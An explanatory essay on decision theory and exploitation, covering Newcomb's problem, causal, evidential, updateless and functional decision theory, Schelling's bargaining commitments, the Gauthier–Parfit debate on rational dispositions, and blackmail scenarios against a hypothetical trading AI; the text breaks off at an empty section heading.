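# Predictors and agents who refuse to reason: can a decision theory be exploited?

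## Predictors, dispositions and what it means to refuse to reason

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. In most textbook problems, the uncertainty comes from nature. Whether it rains, for example, does not depend on what sort of person is deciding whether to take an umbrella. In a smaller and harder group of problems, it comes from a predictor, someone who forecasts an agent's choice from knowledge of how the agent decides, then acts on that forecast. A lender judging whether a borrower will repay is a weak predictor, while philosophers usually imagine a very good one.

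When a predictor is involved, the kind of agent that does best may not be the kind that reasons well. An agent may lose money because others can foresee that it will do the sensible thing, while an opponent may gain from being visibly unable to do so. Philosophers and game theorists have argued for decades over whether such cases reveal a fault in theories of rational choice or only a way for rational people to be unlucky.

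### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

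According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Both theories weight outcomes by probability, but they use different probabilities.

Let p be the chance that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes, and count value in dollars. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of a full box given each act:

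- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000

One-boxing comes out ahead when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy p | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

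The predictor therefore needs to be only slightly better than chance. David Lewis made the point more generally in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He took the average of the agent's confidence in the forecast given each act, and showed that the two theories disagree when that average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With these sums r is 0.001, so the threshold is again 0.5005.

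A causal decision theorist reasons instead that the opaque box is already full or empty, and that nothing the agent does now can change that. If q is the agent's confidence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and the predictor's accuracy, p, does not affect the calculation. A causal decision theorist therefore takes both boxes even against a predictor who has never been wrong.

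The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the argument for two-boxing with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would pay more. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent knows this advice before receiving it, so there seems to be no reason not to follow it. One-boxers reply that they leave with a million and two-boxers leave with a thousand.

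Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. It was already unavailable when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. He admitted that this would not persuade a one-boxer, but he also found an asymmetry. If the predictor instead announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to violate EDT, the announcement makes the rewarded act excellent news, so EDT endorses it. A predictor can therefore deny the million to a causal decision theorist who knows the rule in advance, but can do this to an evidential decision theorist only if the rule comes as a surprise.

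Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 respondents favoured one box and 39% favoured both. Among the 48 who specialised in decision theory, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured both.

### Acts, dispositions and commitments

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing acts, dispositions and commitments, which happen at different times. An act is what the agent does when the boxes are in front of her. A disposition is how she would act in a given situation, whether or not it ever arises. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of her own later options.

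The predictor can't observe the act before it happens, so he can only examine the agent beforehand. In the textbook's version, he scans her brain the night before. Lewis thought the clearest case was simulation, in which the predictor builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of her predicament and watches what it does. In both versions, the money depends on the agent's disposition, and her act matters only because it usually matches that disposition.

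This is why a commitment can be worth a great deal to someone who would never one-box without it. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns about the boxes before the forecast, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she does nothing, she will take both boxes and can expect $11,000. If she signs a contract that forfeits $2,000 if she takes the transparent box, she will take only the opaque box and can expect $990,000. Signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so CDT favours it if the contract costs less than $979,000. After the forecast, signing can no longer affect the prediction, so the contract is worth nothing to her.

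Not every correlation works like this. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking is harmless. A causal decision theorist would gladly make a binding promise to one-box before the prediction, but would refuse to make a binding promise not to smoke, because it would not remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference arises because the predictor models the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not. Under their proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it, so she one-boxes without a binding promise.

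In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich sets out a position on which a reward for a disposition does not make the act it leads to rational. On this position, cultivating a disposition to one-box is rational preparation, but one-boxing is still irrational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* supports the point with the example of a person who gets a reward each time they honestly believe the conclusion of a bad argument. The person benefits from the belief, but the reward does not make the argument any better.

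The usual answer is that Newcomb's predictor does not reward bad reasoning as such, because he pays anyone he expects to take one box, however they reach that choice. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* contrasts him with a being who pays only those who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, and who gives nothing to anyone who reaches the same option another way. This contrast motivates the notion of a fair problem, in which payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on which theory produces the behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense, but the alphabet problem is not.

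Whichever side is right about the word "rational", other people respond to an agent's disposition, and they will treat the agent badly if its disposition encourages them to.

### The demand game

Newcomb's predictor has no interests of its own, but ordinary people, who also predict one another, do. Lewis's 1979 paper connected the two cases. He imagined offering $1,000 to each of two prisoners in separate rooms, and a million dollars to each prisoner whose partner declined the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. It is also a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, with the other prisoner taking the predictor's place as a rather unreliable replica.

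Bargaining brings out the trouble more sharply. In the demand game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least one. If the two sums total $10 or less, each player gets what he named. If they total more, both get nothing. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses these rules under the name "symmetrical ultimatum game", and they are a whole-dollar version of what economists call the Nash demand game. Some of the payoffs, with the row player's first:

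| | Other names $1 | Other names $5 | Other names $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names $1** | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Names $5** | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| **Names $9** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Suppose a player knows for certain that the other side will name $9. If she names $1, the total is $10 and she gets $1. If she names $2 or more, the total is at least $11 and she gets nothing, so her best reply is $1. By the same reasoning, her best reply to a known demand of $5 is $5 and, in general, her best reply to any known demand d from $1 to $9 is $10 minus d.

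When the other demand is known and settled, an agent's own choice neither causes it nor provides evidence about it, so CDT and EDT both recommend the response with the larger payoff against that demand. A theory can recommend resisting only if it evaluates something other than the individual responses to the known demand. Updateless decision theory (UDT), for example, has an agent adopt the policy that is best as judged before any observation and then keep to it.

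The other player can be replaced with a rock that has "$9" painted on it. The rock is a fixed player, meaning that its move does not depend on any information or computation about the other side. An agent who can read the paint names $1, and the rock "gets" $9. The agent has better information but ends up with the smaller share. Starting in 2011, writers on decision theory treated this reversal as a puzzle in its own right.

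*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that for any agent X, some fixed player beats X at some task. Which task depends on how X plays against the $9 rock. If X always names $1, the task is playing against X. The rock would collect $9 at this task, while a second copy of X would average at most $5, because the game is symmetrical and there is only $10 to share. If X sometimes names more than $1, the task is playing against the $9 rock. X averages less than $1 at this task, and a rock painted "$1" would do better.

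The argument is sound, but it shows only that no theory does at least as well as every rival in every setting, where a setting includes the opponents. The winning rock differs from task to task, and each one does badly in general. Two $9 rocks that meet get nothing, and a $1 rock gives away most of the money to everyone.

### What "not reasoning" can mean

The rock does not reason, but people use that phrase for at least three conditions, and they have different effects in a bargain.

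A player may be *unable to predict the other side* because they lack the skill or the information. This alone does not lead them to demand $9. If they think the other side is equally likely to demand each whole-dollar amount from $1 to $9, demanding n dollars succeeds with probability (10 − n)/9, so it is worth n × (10 − n)/9 dollars on average. The best demand is then $5, worth about $2.78, while demanding $9 is worth $1. The player still has beliefs about opponents in general, and new evidence can move their demand up or down.

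A player may also choose not to look at information she could have. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends this in a variant of Newcomb's problem that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets as an exercise and credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. The predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays £100,000. An agent who follows EDT knows that once she has seen the contents, whatever they are, she will take both boxes. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that the predictor foresaw two-boxing, so at 95% accuracy she expects £51,000 if she refuses. If she pays, stays ignorant and takes one box, she expects £950,000 less the fee, which is £850,000. Similarly, a player in the demand game might leave the other side's letter unopened because she knows she would give in to whatever it demanded. Her ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it, and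 she can end it at any moment by opening the letter.

A player has a *fixed output* if its move will be the same whatever it learns. The rock is like this by nature, and a negotiator who understands the other side perfectly can become like this by signing away the power to accept less than $9. Such a player may be an excellent predictor, but its predictions make no difference to its move.

If a player will name $9 and nothing the opponent does can change that, the opponent's best reply is $1, whichever of these conditions the player is in. But the conditions differ in how a player comes to be in them, and that bears on whether the player is taking advantage of anyone.

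### Exploitation and merely doing badly

Here, someone exploits an agent if they gain at its expense by adopting a behaviour because the agent's decision theory will lead it to give in.

A causal decision theorist who leaves Newcomb's boxes with $1,000 has done badly, but nobody has exploited her, since in the usual story the predictor wants nothing and gains nothing from her loss. A natural rock, which merely happens to have a 9 on it, doesn't exploit anyone either. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* opens with a line from Arbital, an online encyclopedia, saying that nobody should turn down a field's harvest on the grounds that the yield is unfair. The field would have yielded the same to any farmer. Taking $1 from the rock is like accepting a poor harvest.

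The case is different if a person painted the rock and sent it to the table because he expected the agent to name $1. If he would have painted a 5 or stayed at home had he known she would refuse, then her willingness to give way is part of the reason she faced a 9. Naming $1 may still be her best reply once the rock is in front of her, but the harm came earlier, when he could foresee that reply.

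Suppose one player's theory tells her always to pick the best reply to whatever she predicts, and that others know this. Someone bargaining with her as an equal might hope for $5. But if he can fix his demand at $9 and let her see that he has, he gets $9, because her best reply is to accept $1. Under her theory she never punishes him for this, and the more accurately she predicts, the more safely he can count on her accepting. Does replying optimally to predictions therefore give others a reason to fix their behavior, and if so, can an agent remove that reason without also giving up the harvest from the field?

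## Binding yourself and refusing to listen, 1960 to 1986

Long before decision theorists did, economists recognised that a player who always makes the best reply gives others a reason to fix their demands. Thomas Schelling worked out this point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory, rather than the book itself. Roger Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, quotes the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten crediting Schelling as the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

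### How a buyer gains by tying his hands

Schelling wanted to explain how two people settle on a price when many prices would suit them both. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would gain from trading at any price in between, and each knows this about the other. If one of them insists on a particular price, the other knows that he would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale.

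In Schelling's example, the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller then asks for $17,000, the house would cost the buyer $22,000 including the forfeit, so he would walk away. At $16,000 he still gains $4,000. Any penalty above $4,000 would work equally well. The seller can see that the buyer will not pay more than $16,000, so his best reply is to accept that price.

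The buyer has changed his own incentives, so he isn't bluffing, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it. Schelling summarized this as "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". He also gave the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. The man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Schelling also saw how the bet could fail. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller couldn't approach them all. A worse problem is that the seller may also be able to bind himself. If they bargain by letter, and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives, they may be bound to different prices and lose the sale. Writers on decision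 theory returned to such races to commit from 2019 onwards.

### The broken radio

A bargainer can also gain by cutting off communication. Schelling imagined two people who parachute into unfamiliar country and must find each other. Each has a map and would rather not walk. In a version he tried on an informal sample of people, one parachutist knew both positions and the other knew only his own. Most people in the ignorant role chose to stay where they were, and nearly all in the informed role chose to walk the whole way.

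Schelling thought it was better still to have a radio that can send but not receive. The owner announces his position and says that his receiver is broken and he will wait. His partner would like to suggest meeting halfway, but he can't hear the suggestion. He also can't set out to meet her, because he doesn't know where she is. She walks to him because otherwise they won't meet at all.

For this to work, the partner must receive the message and learn from it where he is, that he can't hear her, and that he will stay put. She also has to believe it. If she suspects his receiver works, she can announce that she is staying put too, and they are back to bargaining. But she doesn't need to know how the radio broke, because her best reply is the same however it broke.

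Schelling remarked that a person who foresees this outcome has a motive to destroy communication. In a popular retelling, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, one parachutist breaks his radio on purpose, and his partner finds out only after they have split the prize. He exploited her if he smashed the radio because he expected her to walk, but was only lucky if it broke on landing.

A reader of the retelling asked what would happen if both parachutists had read Schelling. Suppose each gains 10 from meeting, loses 4 by walking the whole way and loses 2 by walking half of it. Before either transmits, each must decide whether to break their own receiver.

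| | Other keeps receiver | Other breaks receiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps receiver** | 8, 8 | 6, 10 |
| **Breaks receiver** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each would like to be the only one to break a receiver. If they choose independently and follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither gains by changing alone) is for each to break their receiver with probability 1/4. Keeping it is then worth 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 6 = 7.5, and breaking it is worth 3/4 × 10 = 7.5. One time in sixteen, both break their receivers and they fail to meet. Each averages 7.5, less than the 8 they would have had if neither had known the trick.

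### The thrown-away steering wheel

The table has the same structure as Chicken, a game to which Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Two drivers speed towards each other along the white line of a straight road, and the one who swerves first loses face. If neither swerves, both die. An article in the *New Statesman* describes how a driver might gain by pretending to be drunk or by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. In Schelling's version, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop.

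At first, each driver hopes that the other will swerve. Once one driver has thrown his steering wheel away, he will go straight whatever happens. The other driver can no longer frighten him into swerving, and only she can prevent a crash, so she swerves. Schelling compared such moves to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may still be able to prevent it after the other no longer can.

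The other driver must learn that the wheel is gone while she still has time to turn. If she is looking the other way, the first driver has given up his ability to save himself and gained nothing. She must also understand what she sees and still be able to steer. The tactic therefore works against someone who notices and reasons, but leads to a crash against another driver who cannot change course.

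The driver can no longer change course, whatever he sees. The parachutist can still walk, but he has no information that would make walking worthwhile. Staying put is his best option given what he knows, so his partner can rely on him to do it without supposing that he is stubborn or mad.

Feigned drunkenness works only if the other driver believes it, since a sober man who looks drunk can still swerve at the last moment. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn called this group of tactics the "rationality of irrationality". His definition, quoted in a Hudson Institute collection of his remarks, covers cases where someone gains from behaving irrationally and cases where he gains because others expect him to.

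### Deafness as a defence

A person who expects a threat can use the same methods. Schelling was concerned with threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as a threat to ram a car that doesn't give way. The threatener makes such a threat only because he expects it to work. If the victim has visibly committed herself to refuse, he can expect only a collision. If she can't receive messages, he can't tell her what he wants. A kidnapper, for example, can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the hostage's friends or relatives. Schelling suggested that a law confining all of them as soon as a kidnapping occurred could make kidnapping unprofitable, though he admitted that it might be impractical.

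He added that genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief may be the best protection, since they are more convincing than a pretence. But they protect the victim only if the threatener learns of them before he binds himself to carry out the threat. If he commits himself without realising that she won't respond, perhaps because she is out of town when his message arrives, both of them lose.

The unopened letter in the demand game is a defence of this kind, since nobody gains by fixing a demand of $9 when they can see that the other player can't read it. But she also can't adjust to a natural rock. If she names $5 against a rock with a 9 on it, she gets nothing instead of $1.

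### Parfit's armed robbery

Schelling asked which tactics work. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" to ask what those tactics show about rationality. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold. The man has called the police, but they are fifteen minutes away. The robber says that unless he has the gold in five minutes, he will start shooting the man's children one by one.

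Even if the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the family to stop them describing his car. If the man ignores him, the robber may shoot one child to prove that he means it. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks for more.

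The robber now has no threat that will get the safe open, so his best option is to flee before the police arrive. He also has less reason to kill the man, because the man is in no state to write down his number plate. The man might hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

Unlike the driver, who can no longer steer, the man can still open the safe. The drug protects him by breaking the usual connection between what people threaten him with and what he does. As with the wheel, the other side must notice the change and respond sensibly to it, so the drug would not help against a robber who was too angry or confused to give up.

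Parfit concluded that it can be rational to cause oneself to act irrationally. In his view, on any plausible theory the man should take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Asking someone to shoot your children because you love them makes no sense, even if being in a state to say so saves their lives.

The example of a drugged man may seem too odd to prove much, since one could say that he isn't really choosing. The question is harder when the agent is calm, understands her situation and has a disposition that harms her only occasionally.

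### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier defended the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was thinking mainly of promises made in a prisoner's dilemma, such as an agreement to help each other that either person could break after getting the help. Gauthier compared two dispositions that people might bring to it:

- A *straightforward maximiser* always does what is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. She breaks the agreement whenever that pays.
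- A *constrained maximiser* keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people she expects to keep it too. With everyone else, she behaves as a straightforward maximiser would.

If people can tell constrained maximisers from straightforward ones, they will make agreements only with the constrained ones, who therefore do better. As Duncan MacIntosh sets out the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because of the cooperation it makes possible, and rational to act on it once one has rationally acquired it. Stephen Darwall explains that Gauthier considered constrained maximisation the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful one to believe.

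Unlike a rock, a constrained maximiser adjusts to the people she meets. But Gauthier saw that if others know she will join any scheme that leaves her slightly better off, they have an incentive to offer her only slightly more than nothing, much as the $9 demand does. He therefore argued that she should cooperate only on terms that are close to fair.

Jordan Howard Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* examines Gauthier's argument about agents whose dispositions are completely transparent. Gauthier rejected the argument that straightforward maximisers do better because they can take advantage of anyone who cooperates. That argument assumes that others are equally likely to cooperate whichever disposition one has, which is false if they can see the disposition. The disagreement resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, but Gauthier was comparing dispositions that the agent could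 adopt before others responded to them, and a causal decision theorist could accept that comparison.

### How readable people need to be

Real people are neither transparent nor completely opaque. Gauthier called them translucent, and worked out how well they must read one another for the constrained disposition to pay. Let cheating someone who cooperates be worth 1, and being the person cheated be worth 0. The other quantities are:

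| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u' | Value to each person when neither cooperates |
| u'' | Value to each person when both cooperate, with 0 < u' < u'' < 1 |
| r | Share of constrained maximisers in the population |
| p | Chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate |
| q | Chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who recognises and cheats her |

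In every other case, both people fall back on not cooperating and get u'.

A constrained maximiser starts from u'. She meets another constrained maximiser and cooperates with probability r × p, which adds u'' − u'. She meets a straightforward maximiser and gets cheated with probability (1 − r) × q, which costs her u'. Her expected value is:

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser also starts from u'. He meets and cheats a constrained maximiser with probability r × q, which adds 1 − u'. His expected value is:

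u' + rq(1 − u')

The constrained disposition is better when the first value is larger. Subtracting u' from both and moving the cost of being cheated to the other side gives:

rp(u'' − u') > rq(1 − u') + (1 − r)qu'

Dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

**p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))**

The ratio p/q compares successful recognition with harmful mistakes. The first term on the right grows as cheating becomes more tempting relative to the gain from cooperating. The second grows as constrained maximisers become rarer, because they then meet more people who may cheat them.

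If u' is 1/3, u'' is 2/3 and r is 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/2 × 1/3)/(1/2 × 1/3) = 1, so p/q must exceed 3. Constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognise and cooperate with one another as to let a straightforward maximiser cheat them. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the ratio is exactly 3 and both dispositions are worth 0.4. If q falls to 0.1, the constrained disposition is worth about 0.42 and the straightforward one about 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, they are worth about 0.38 and 0.43.

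With the same values of u' and u'', the required ratio changes sharply with the population:

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

A few trustworthy people among many cheats therefore need to be excellent judges of character. The model also takes p and q as given, but a straightforward maximiser has a reason to practise looking trustworthy, which would raise q.

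Parfit could accept this entire calculation. It shows when someone benefits from being a constrained maximiser, but not whether a person who could safely cheat today has a reason not to. To show that they do, Gauthier needed the further principle that acts are rational if they come from a rational disposition.

### Does a useful disposition make its acts rational?

Parfit rejected that principle in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality* (2001). He argued that it could be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, but irrational to act on it. One of his objections was that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. It may benefit us to be trustworthy until a partner has done her share of the work, and to stop immediately afterwards. Gauthier then has to explain why the earlier disposition should govern the later act.

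Richard Chappell raises a further objection to the principle in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rationality exceeds some minimal level. It would clearly be in your interests to fall below that level, so if you had a pill that would do it, you should take it. Suppose you then walk into traffic because of some absurd reasoning. If every act that comes from a rationally acquired disposition is rational, walking into traffic is rational too, which is very hard to believe.

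Gauthier's defenders can reply, as a commenter on Chappell's essay did, that the problem is unfair because the demon punishes a way of thinking rather than any act. A promise is different, because people trust a promiser because of what they expect her to do. Gauthier therefore has a good reason to narrow his principle to dispositions that benefit the agent through the acts they would produce, in which case the demon example refutes only the unrestricted version.

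The narrower principle does cover another of Chappell's cases, adapted from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe does so. Joe then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, whatever the consequences. Tom can see this, so he leaves Joe alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and makes the threat anyway. Joe ignores it, and they both die.

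Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that without the pill Joe would shine Tom's shoes 50 times, losing 1 each time. With the pill, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a glitch that would lose him 10,000. His expected loss is then 10 rather than 50, so he should take the pill. But if the glitch happens, he must choose between losing 1 and losing 10,000. Under Gauthier's principle, we judge his refusal by comparing 10 with 50, whereas Parfit compares 1 with 10,000.

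Another commenter argued that Joe only needed Tom to believe he would ignore threats, and didn't need to be irrational. Once Tom believes this and stays away, Joe loses nothing by ignoring threats. That is true while the deterrent works, but it doesn't help Joe after the glitch. Joe also can't just pretend that he would ignore threats if Tom can read his disposition accurately.

Gauthier later made a concession in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), proposing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if one can expect to do at least as well as if one had never adopted it. Someone who keeps a promise after receiving help usually passes this test, because she is better off than if she had never made the agreement. Joe fails it, because he would have been better off if he had shined the shoes and never taken the pill.

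The revised test gives a more believable answer about Joe, but it barely helps the player in the demand game. Suppose she resolves to refuse anything less than $5, and an opponent fixes his demand at $9 anyway. Refusing gets her nothing, while without the resolution she would have had $1, so by the test she should give in. An opponent who knows she follows the test can foresee this before he fixes his demand, so her resolution gives him no reason to ask for less.

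## Choosing a policy in advance as an answer to threats, from 2009

By Gauthier's 1994 test, the player in the demand game should give in to the $9 demand. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), under which she keeps to the policy she judged best beforehand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) names Gauthier as a forerunner of this approach. It separates UDT into two ideas and uses three blackmail cases to show what goes wrong without them.

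### Policies and shared outputs

An agent who follows CDT or EDT looks at what she has observed and then asks which act is best. An updateless agent works in a different order:

1. She lists everything she might observe, and the acts open to her in each case.
2. She forms every possible policy by assigning one of those acts to each observation.
3. For each policy, she works out how well she would do on average if she held it, allowing for what predictors would do on foreseeing it.
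4. She selects the policy with the highest average, checks what she has in fact observed, and does what the policy assigns to it.

An agent who chooses a policy in advance can always behave like someone who picks the best act after each observation, because that behaviour is one of the policies she can choose. She can also choose policies that such a person wouldn't follow. Judged beforehand, she therefore does at least as well by choosing a policy, and may do better.

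The third step is the difficult one, because the agent must decide what else would be different if her policy were different. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A program that follows CDT treats the other copy's move as fixed. If p is the chance that the other copy cooperates, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so both copies defect and get 1. Under UDT, each copy treats its choice as the output of a procedure that both are running. Both copies cooperate, because the only possible outcomes are then 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect.

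Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, working on the same sum. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one showing a different answer should imagine the other showing it too. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like a second calculator. Functional decision theory (FDT) is based on this idea. In the version they prefer, the agent chooses between policies, as in UDT, so the two theories give the same advice about the threats below.

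MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the differences between the theories compactly. Let U be the value of the outcome, D the agent's act, O her observation, and R the rule by which she turns observations into acts. Let "do" mean setting something from outside, so that only its effects change. Each theory tells her to maximise the average value of U, but under different conditions:

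- EDT: given D and O
- CDT: given do(D) and O
- FDT: given do(R)

The last line omits the observation O, which makes FDT updateless. FDT also counts logical consequences among the effects of changing R, so a change in the agent's rule changes her twin's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the two features have different effects. A version of CDT without O would still defect against a twin, but it would take one box in the next problem.

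### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box after seeing that both are full.

Someone who follows CDT and sees the million takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Someone who follows EDT does the same, because she can already see the million and her choice is no longer news about it. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. An updateless agent compares four policies:

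| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

An agent that follows the policy in the top row gets $1,000,000 in 99% of cases, and $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. An agent that always takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, and $1,000 in the rest. UDT recommends the policy in the top row, which means leaving behind $1,000 that the agent can see.

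To make this seem less strange, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case of Parfit's. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive, and she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is safe, he gains nothing by paying. So if he follows CDT or EDT and knows how he will reason, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves him in the desert. His life corresponds to the million, and the fare to the $1,000 in the first box.

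Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how the stories present the choice, and concede that the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones. Those overtones weaken the comparison, since someone may think the hitchhiker should pay because he promised to or because he owes the driver his life, and neither reason applies to choosing boxes.

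### The letter about the scandal

The blackmail cases concern an artificial agent that has become rich on the stock market. An honest researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message.

In Evidential Blackmail, there are rumours about the head of a company in which the agent has invested. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a letter asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

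- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. An agent that follows EDT reasons that, given the letter, paying would mean there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing would mean there is one and a loss of $150 million. It therefore pays. But the payment doesn't prevent any scandal, as the average losses under each policy show:

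| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter; loses $100m | No letter; loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter; loses $150m | $0.6m |

This is exploitation in the full sense, since the researcher writes the letter only because she knows the agent's theory will make it pay. A CDT agent refuses to pay because nothing it does after reading the letter affects the scandal, and a UDT agent refuses because that is the better policy.

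Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a rumour of termites and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". An EDT agent pays even if she already knows that she will, so it doesn't help to reply, as defenders of EDT often do, that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing more about the world from her acts.

They also find something odd in the causal decision theorist's refusal. If there are termites and someone asks her what would have happened had she paid, she will say that she would have had the letter, the termites and less money, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent answers that the letter would never have come.

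### The virus

In Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher has written a computer virus that will crash the market a day after she releases it, costing her and the agent at least $150 million each. The only way to stop it is for the agent to send her $100 million within 24 hours. She hates risk, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing, so CDT recommends paying. Yudkowsky and Soares find that EDT also recommends paying in a similar case, because the agent can already see that the threat is real. The researcher can foresee that the agent will pay, and so releases the virus.

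If the agent's policy were to refuse, she would not release the virus and the agent would lose nothing. CDT therefore recommends that, before she reads its code, the agent pay for a way to bind itself to refusing. If the agent has not done so when the threat arrives, CDT recommends paying her. UDT recommends refusing even if the agent has not bound itself.

### The old copy of the code

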